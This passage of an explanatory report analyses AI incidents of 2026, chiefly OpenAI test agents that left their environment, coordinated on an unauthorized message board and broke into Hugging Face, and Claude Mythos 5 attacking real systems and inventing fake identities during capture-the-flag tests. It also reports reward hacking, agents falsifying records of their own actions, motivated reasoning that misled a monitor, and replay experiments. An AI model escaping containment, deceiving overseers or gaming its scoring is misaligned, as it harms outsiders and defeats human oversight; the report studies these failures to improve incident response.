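Outsiders studying the same models made little progress. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts to get five GPT models to mention goblins, made before OpenAI had explained the habit. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in none. Goblins came up twice in 50 open-ended answers about fantasy and adventure, given without a system prompt. Its conclusion was that the results were evidence against the habit being an artifact of training from human feedback, and slightly favored the idea that it was a state coding personas sometimes bring out.

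The habit was hard to detect partly because of the questions. The models used goblins as metaphors in conversations about something else, and a model can do that without naming "goblin" as its favorite word. Ten answers per model are also too few to detect a rare habit. The same post included a fairly close guess from the blogger known as slatestarcodex, who suggested that a few human raters had loved goblin imagery and training had exaggerated their taste. Nobody outside OpenAI had the reward scores needed to check this.

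OpenAI's investigation was easier because the company could count the behavior with a text search, had traffic labeled with the relevant condition, and had kept the outputs from training. An investigation of dishonesty would usually have only the training outputs.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, another forum post, argues that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun. It suggests that most rewards that leak into other conditions will have effects that are harder to spot, such as changes in how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question. It concludes that such leaks are much more common than the known cases, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it. Even style is often hard to measure usefully. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common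 form of reward hacking. Length is easy to measure, but some answers need to be long.

Measuring a value takes much more work, as an experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it learned to ignore suggestions.

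No text search would have found this deference, because the answer "D" looks the same whether the model calculated it or copied it. The researchers had to ask each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and check whether the answers changed to match, a test they could design because they already suspected deference.

Honesty raises the same difficulty in real products. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI canceled the release in September 2026 because the model had gotten worse at honesty and at asking permission. It sometimes misinformed users about what it had and hadn't done. To count such cases, a grader has to compare each of the model's reports with a record of its actions, and graders make mistakes. Suppose one report in 1,000 is dishonest, and the grader flags all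 of the dishonest reports and 1% of the honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged reports will be dishonest, so an engineer who compares reward scores for flagged and unflagged reports will mostly be studying the grader's errors.

Dishonesty also has no label like "Nerdy". Engineers can split the traffic by task, tool or session length, but they have to guess which split matters, and there may be none that concentrates the problem 78-fold. The saved training outputs would still help, particularly if the company stores the score from every reward signal and not just the total, but somebody would first have to sort the honest outputs from the dishonest ones.

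OpenAI now says it will publish reports of behavioral incidents whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behavior. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes six incidents that the company disclosed in September 2026, including cases where models invented a citation or instructed future instances of themselves to lie. The policy is sensible, because even the goblin habit, a far simpler problem, took about five months to get from the first measurement to a published explanation.

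Finally, OpenAI could delete the Nerdy reward because it needed neither the reward nor the personality. But the company may need the signals behind a dishonest report. For instance, a reward for finished tasks also favors a false claim to have finished whenever the scoring program fails to catch it. If engineers traced the dishonesty to that reward, they would have to keep the reward and improve the scoring.

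## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026: warnings handled as ordinary faults

OpenAI's slow response to the goblin habit did no harm, but in 2026 the company was also slow to act on a much more dangerous behavior. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing left their intended environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen some of this behavior more than six weeks before the break-in.

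The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had not planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

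At least some agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others declined to take part. This makes the incident a value-related failure, since the agent that went ahead already understood its instructions.

### The response timeline

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did | Days before July 19 |
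|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response disclosed | 54 |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 22 |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity took down an internal service | Opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the service, resumed evaluations on July 7 | 15 |
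| July 11 to 13 | No alert about the intrusion at Hugging Face, then at its peak | Nothing | 8 to 6 |
| July 19 | A security alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym the same day | 0 |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, the two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on July 21.

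OpenAI's repair time depends heavily on which signal it is measured from. Responders began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on July 19, which is respectable for a complicated security incident. The delay was 54 days if measured from the team's observation in late May. The first three signals came about 46, 14 and 7 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began on July 11.

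Even the last delay did harm. Less than three hours after the July 19 alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Why the early responses may have seemed reasonable

An evaluation of hacking produces suspicious traffic by design. When responders traced the June 27 alert to ExploitGym, they probably thought they had explained it, though this is a guess because OpenAI has not published their reasoning. Reliability engineers reason the same way when they trace a surge in traffic to a scheduled load test and close the alert. But the agents had permission to attack only the targets in the test, so tracing the activity to ExploitGym did not show that it was allowed.

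The response on July 5 was competent as ordinary security work. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the failed service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day they told the software's developer about the flaw.

However, the leaders of that response did not understand why the message board mattered. One team had seen agents using it in May, and the responders to the June alert had seen it again. This information does not seem to have reached the people who decided to resume the evaluations.

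The company's procedures may have contributed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the incident, has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Employees could report a concern under the AI safety plan, but on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. A security team investigates how an intruder got in and how to keep it out, and has less reason to ask why a model was trying to get in or whether the same model would try again.

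### Why restoring the service did not end the incident

The rebuilt service came online early on July 6. Within 47 hours, agents had found another way to reach the internet through it. By the end of July 8, they had also replaced the message board that the rebuild had erased.

The repair removed a route without addressing the reasons for using it. OpenAI resumed the evaluations with the same research model, which it had trained during the period when agents had the first message board and unauthorized internet access. The evaluations still included tasks that no model had ever solved. A model that has learned to get around obstacles may look for a new route after engineers close the old one, which a bug in a network device would not do.

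The rebuild accidentally tested what would happen without the old route and the old message board. The behavior came back within two days, so neither can have been the root cause. Both were contributing factors because they let agents share discoveries and build on one another's work.

Restoring the service again after July 13 and switching to a different model would not have been enough either. On July 19, agents running another internal model found material earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to clean up what the agents had left behind as well as deal with the model, much as it had to remove goblin references from its training data after dropping the reward.

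### A severity rule that would have escalated the warnings

Reliability teams give each incident a severity level, which determines whom they call and how fast. They usually base it on the harm to users. By that measure, the observation in May and the alert in June scored close to zero, and the July 4 outage affected only OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says the whole incident had no effect on its customers' data or its products. A company that counted only harm to its own users could have rated a break-in at another company as minor.

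A better rule would base severity on the boundary an agent crosses. If an agent reaches a network, an account or another agent it was not supposed to access, staff should treat the event as serious even if nothing has broken. They should pause the run until someone outside the team that needs the results approves a restart. Under this rule, the forbidden internet access in May, the unauthorized message board in June and the administrator access on July 5 would each have required escalation.

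The rule should also raise the severity when a behavior recurs. With a shared record of such events, the June responders would have known that another team had seen agents using a message board a month earlier, during training. They would have found a persistent behavior harder to dismiss than a single strange run.

Pausing too often is disruptive, and OpenAI found that unauthorized communication occurred at a fairly steady rate throughout one training run, so a crude rule might page people constantly. But pausing a test is much less disruptive than taking down a public service. It delays research but doesn't affect users, so it should require weaker evidence.

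OpenAI is now developing severity levels of roughly this kind. Its proposed triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. OpenAI aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under these limits, responders would have stopped the agents by about 1:03 PM UTC on July 19, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

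The 30-minute limit applies only to the most severe category, so whether the rule would have worked on June 27 depends on how OpenAI would have graded the alert. The alert was genuine, so a responder could not have dismissed it as false, but OpenAI has not published the boundaries between its severity levels.

The company also says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved its ability to detect this type of behavior after studying the break-in. The employees who noticed the message board in May gave a much earlier warning without the monitor.

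### What OpenAI found in the training and the tasks

OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions of its models in millions of past runs and identified several contributing factors.

| Factor | What OpenAI found | Planned remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for getting around obstacles | Probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run | Score how a model completes a task as well as whether it does |
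| Tasks with no known solution | Agents seldom gave up on them | Reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Very long runs | Agents given more room to reason were likelier to join the message board | Train models to keep to their task and permissions over long periods |
| Unauthorized communication | Serious cases rose sharply during training | Train models to distrust unauthorized instructions |
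| Weaker safeguards in tests | Attacks on infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software | Monitor the reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in RL or evaluations |

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, which is a case of reward hacking. The agent received a high reward, so training made that behavior more likely.

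OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of useful training. It teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and some apparently learned to collaborate even when the tool was switched off. The goblin habit may have spread in a similar way.

The figures on unsolved tasks are striking. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

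(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 0.47 ÷ 0.01 = 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This helps explain which agents misbehaved, but it doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working longer, which gives it more chances to find the message board.

Training models to stop when a task is impossible would be a better remedy than deleting all 198 tasks, because models will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work. But it is difficult to reward stopping without teaching models to give up on tasks they could have solved. Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, but others may only have been too hard for the models so far, and an evaluation needs hard tasks to measure progress.

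The evidence fits several contributing factors better than a single root cause. OpenAI has not published the result of training a similar model without the faulty rewards, so nobody outside the company can say how much those rewards mattered. The 100-fold reduction in preliminary experiments shows that a better prompt can suppress the behavior, as the goblin instruction did in Codex, but the disposition may remain.

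OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may have been rare, but the contributing factors were not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. A cause specific to OpenAI's training cannot explain all of these cases.

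### Quarantine and the pause in training

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew was using the research model's family and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint still receiving a little traffic. A company needs a complete inventory of its checkpoints to quarantine a model, just as it needs an inventory of its servers to remove a faulty program.

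Quarantine is a stronger measure than the July 5 repair because it takes the learned behavior out of use along with the model. But it also limits the investigation, because OpenAI encrypted the weights and restricted them even from its own researchers. For the time being, nobody could replay the incident with one detail changed or test whether a proposed cause brought the behavior back.

OpenAI also slowed its other work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for release. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. This was like the launch freeze an error budget imposes, but it came during training, and OpenAI published no numerical threshold for ending it.

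Finally, OpenAI is centralizing its incident response. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behavior to its AI safety plan and specifying which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes address the failure of early July more directly than better isolation does, because isolation makes an escape harder but someone still has to recognize one when it happens.

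### What outside investigators added

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the safety research group Redwood Research on a separate report, released the same day as OpenAI's. For the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

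METR found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find the solutions online. According to METR's more precise account of the motive, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, well before they attacked Hugging Face. But they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how it worked so that they could fool it.

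OpenAI's summary gives the same account of the scoring program and adds that the program made no such check. The agents had nothing to gain from the break-in, so hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed their motive.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The cases it found were all small experiments and easy to spot. Still, investigators of a model's behavior need records that the model cannot change, whereas an engineer writing a postmortem for a web service can usually assume that the service did not falsify its logs.

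The outside investigators' access had serious limits. They could not run the research model, and the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report beyond its general scope and terms, but METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. Several of those conclusions are unflattering to OpenAI, so a commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, went too far in arguing that OpenAI's power to redact meant the report was not independent in any sense.

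The scope was a bigger limit, because OpenAI restricted the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out the observation in May and the containment after July 19. The scope also excluded the model's training, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. The outside reviewers therefore examined what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff had not stopped them, which only OpenAI examined.

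OpenAI has not said whom the team in May told about the message board, or what criteria the on-call staff used in June. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for fuller investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by outsiders who can run the models involved and analyze the training data.

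### Reporting duties and blameless postmortems

The law may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an official there told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Such reports are exempt from California's public records law. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that this duty applies once a company has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. Publishing still exposed the company to legal trouble. By early August, 15 state attorneys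 general had told it to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A lawsuit, which OpenAI calls meritless, followed in September, and California's attorney general then issued a subpoena.

This pressure makes a blameless postmortem harder to write. An engineer who explains candidly why the June 27 run seemed safe to continue may be supplying evidence against the company. OpenAI's report names no employees, as a blameless postmortem should, but it also leaves out the reasons for their decisions, which other companies most need to learn. The European Commission has tried to reduce this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this doesn't protect a company from lawsuits in the United States.

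Whether OpenAI classifies an event as a security incident or as misalignment also affects what the public learns. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion one day after linking it to its own agents. It did not handle the takeover of a dormant German wiki, which agents had used to exchange messages that spring, in the same way. SiliconANGLE reported that this was because OpenAI saw the takeover as another instance of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI later filed an EU incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the rest of the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident.

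## Claude Mythos 5's attacks during tests in 2026: what replays showed about the cause

Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic deployed in June 2026, carried out attacks during tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then reran the incidents with one detail changed. Nobody could do this for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind it. The Mythos 5 results did not support the explanation Anthropic had published before the experiments.

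### Two sets of incidents

In all of these incidents, a model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left the connection open.

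| Model | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into neighboring systems after its own target shut down | It recognized a real company's name and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
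| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after failing to abort an impossible task | It used up its token allowance |

Anthropic disclosed three of the four cases on July 30. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR to review. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

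AISI deliberately gave the models internet access to learn what a model could do with an attacker's usual resources. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

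### AISI's response and its list of causes

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring of the tests themselves. The evaluation team began investigating within minutes and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, whereas OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its evaluation. But the agents in AISI's tests had started taking unsanctioned actions on July 25, so the people they targeted were exposed for about three days.

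AISI did not name a root cause. It listed several contributing factors:

- The agents kept searching for a way to finish the task, including ways their operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no permitted solution.
- The internet was open, and AISI had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought a model with safety training needed telling.

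AISI reported that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, which weakens the case that the faulty prompt was the cause. In AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). Five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The attacks required open internet access, but that access can't explain why one model was responsible for nearly all of them. The comparison between models is rough because the faulty prompt may not have affected them all equally and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

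AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised the design of its tests, and it was resuming most of the paused ones, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes should help contain any model, but they don't address whatever made Mythos 5 behave worse than the others.

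### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In its July 30 report, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures. Claude's written reasoning had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the company inferred that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Under that explanation, the fault was the open internet connection, and the fix was to close it.

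The open connection passes the removal test, since a properly isolated model could not have attacked anybody. But that is true of any model that does harm online, and passing the test doesn't show how Claude would behave in the many jobs that require an internet connection.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the inference. It said it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Under the definitions used here, these findings change the classification of the failure from operational to value-related.

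Anthropic blamed the error on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a fair excuse, but the company had reason for doubt. It had already reported in the Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. AISI was more careful, saying in its August report that it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

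### How a replay tests a cause

A replay begins with the record of an incident. The investigators choose a decision point, such as the moment before the model commits to an attack, and cut the record there. They change one fact in it and let the model continue many times, while a second model invents plausible responses from the outside world so that nothing real is at risk. Then they compare how often the model attacks with and without the change:

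effect of the fact = share of attacks with the change − share of attacks without it

This restoration test requires only editing some text. No one can run it on an engineer, who can't go back and decide again without having seen the alert.

The internal research model's case shows why a single transcript isn't enough to tell how a model tends to behave. After breaking into several systems, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original transcript isn't good evidence that it respects real companies once it notices them. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent,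 and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped.

Replays have limits. The second model's invented responses may be unrealistic, and the replayed model starts from a transcript in which it has often already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic also relied on models to grade most of the outputs.

### What changed Claude's behavior and what did not

Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from two points, one before it had done anything harmful and one where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Investigators added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations from the later point, up from about 11%. It acted outside the test in about 45% of those continuations with or without the signs.

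Extra evidence that the targets were real mostly affected what Mythos 5 wrote, not whether it attacked. If the model had attacked because it took its targets for simulations, this evidence should have prevented many of the attacks. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

When Anthropic made a blunter change, adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its stated belief therefore had some influence, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain that a target was real. It should have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the target was fake.

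The timing of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the message. It never stopped without the message. If the effect keeps fading, an instruction at the start of a 10-hour test may do very little by the end.

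Opus 4.7's reasoning, by contrast, explicitly described the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

| Detail added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
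| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference to its behavior, but evidence about permission made a large difference. An investigator who had only the logs might have classified both attacks as "mistook a real system for part of the test", and would have missed that a clear notice about permission deters Opus 4.7 much better than further signs of reality deter Mythos 5.

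The internal research model had no way to end its task. When Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work. A working exit is an easy fix for any company that runs such tests, and the need for one fits OpenAI's finding that its agents misbehaved mostly on tasks they could not solve.

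Anthropic also replayed the same transcript with different models, a comparison nobody published for Grok. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to take the next step about 23% of the time. Opus 5 declined every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, so the situation alone did not produce the attack. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were continuing another model's work for a single turn. The result also did not hold for the internal research model's transcript, where Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

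### AISI's replays with a real, unrelated person

AISI replayed the attack on the software maintainer from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The transcript of a long task doesn't fit in a model's working memory, so the software running the model periodically replaces it with a summary that the model writes. The researchers edited this summary by removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

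With all 16 facts in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 89%. The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack. Once they had added about four facts, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it returned to the task.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 replays and continued in three.

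These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line was enough. The difference is most likely due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while AISI's facts were part of a long summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to act. The fading scope reminder suggests that position matters a great deal. The attack on the maintainer was also further along, and AISI counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. Researchers could test the effect of position by moving the same sentence between the two places in one transcript.

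Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Of the seven models AISI compared, six frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm, and only Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many real projects do. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability doesn't explain this well. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", because all the bad arguments favored continuing the task.

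The last point is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so the model could support that conclusion with good evidence and had little need for bad arguments. Its errors would have tended to point toward a simulation even if it had no motive to believe in one. The 25 attacks out of 25 are much stronger evidence that the model's conclusions were not controlling its actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, the same day as AISI's study, called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In September, Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four cases, but AISI reported that the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged them.

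The two organizations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models notice they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

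### Simulated versions of the attacks

Replays start in the middle of an incident, so they can't show how often a model would get into one. To measure that, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tests that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI built 100 scenarios of its own and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

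| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the other Claude models in both tests. The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ so much between the tests that the percentages mean little outside the test that produced them. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, which explains part of the difference. Anthropic's tests also use a second model, the auditor, which plays the outside world and tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and it doesn't know how often ordinary users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. A company therefore can't use the 31% as a failure rate for Opus 5 in its product.

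A deeper problem is that the tests are simulations, so a model that says so is right. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. The models may have shown the same biased reasoning as in the incidents, or they may have recognized a mock-up, which would be far less worrying.

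Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave either better or worse. In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* experiments of 2025, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real. The effect probably depends on whether the model suspects that someone is grading its conduct, which gives it a reason to be careful, or thinks only that its targets are fake, which removes one.

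AISI advises evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because models say this outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. A model that excuses harm whenever it decides the world is fake will sometimes excuse real harm.

### What a model's account is worth in a postmortem

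The writer of a blameless postmortem depends on engineers' testimony and mostly believes it. The reasoning a model wrote during an incident and its answers to questions about the incident can provide similar evidence, but Mythos 5's were much less reliable than an engineer's testimony usually is.

Mythos 5's written reasoning is a poor record of what the evidence showed, even though it dates from the moment of decision, like an engineer's notes during an outage. To test it, Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, so the model was able to recognize the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly labeled its evidence as real in three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

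A model's written reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the transcript of the attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. It accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, as Anthropic's staff had done in July.

Mythos 5's answers to later questions depended on when Anthropic asked and how it worded the question. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, it hardly ever did. It was twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% against 13%). When it conceded a small risk and Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it in 56% of exchanges withdrew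 the concession and said there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

A model's confessions deserve as much suspicion as its denials. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the company's system. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none. This was true, but the question strongly suggested the answer. Human witnesses also give way to leading questions, so good interviewers avoid them.

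Engineers also rationalize and have imperfect memories, but they do remember the incident. A model questioned afterward generates new text from the transcript, using the same weights whose bias the investigators are trying to assess. However, unlike with a human witness, investigators can ask a model the same question at hundreds of points in the incident and check its account by acting on it.

Opus 4.7 said it attacked because it thought it had permission, and a notice denying permission stopped most of its attacks. Mythos 5 said it attacked because its targets were simulated, but signs that they were real did not stop most of its attacks. A postmortem can reasonably accept Opus 4.7's explanation as part of the cause and reject Mythos 5's. A model's stated reasons are hypotheses until someone tests them this way.

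It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 was insincere or only biased. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. The translations sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The company has published the full transcript for others to examine, but only people with access to Mythos 5 can replay it. Replays can't show where the bias came from, because every continuation starts with the same weights.

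## What in training made Claude Mythos 5 reckless: a search without a single root cause

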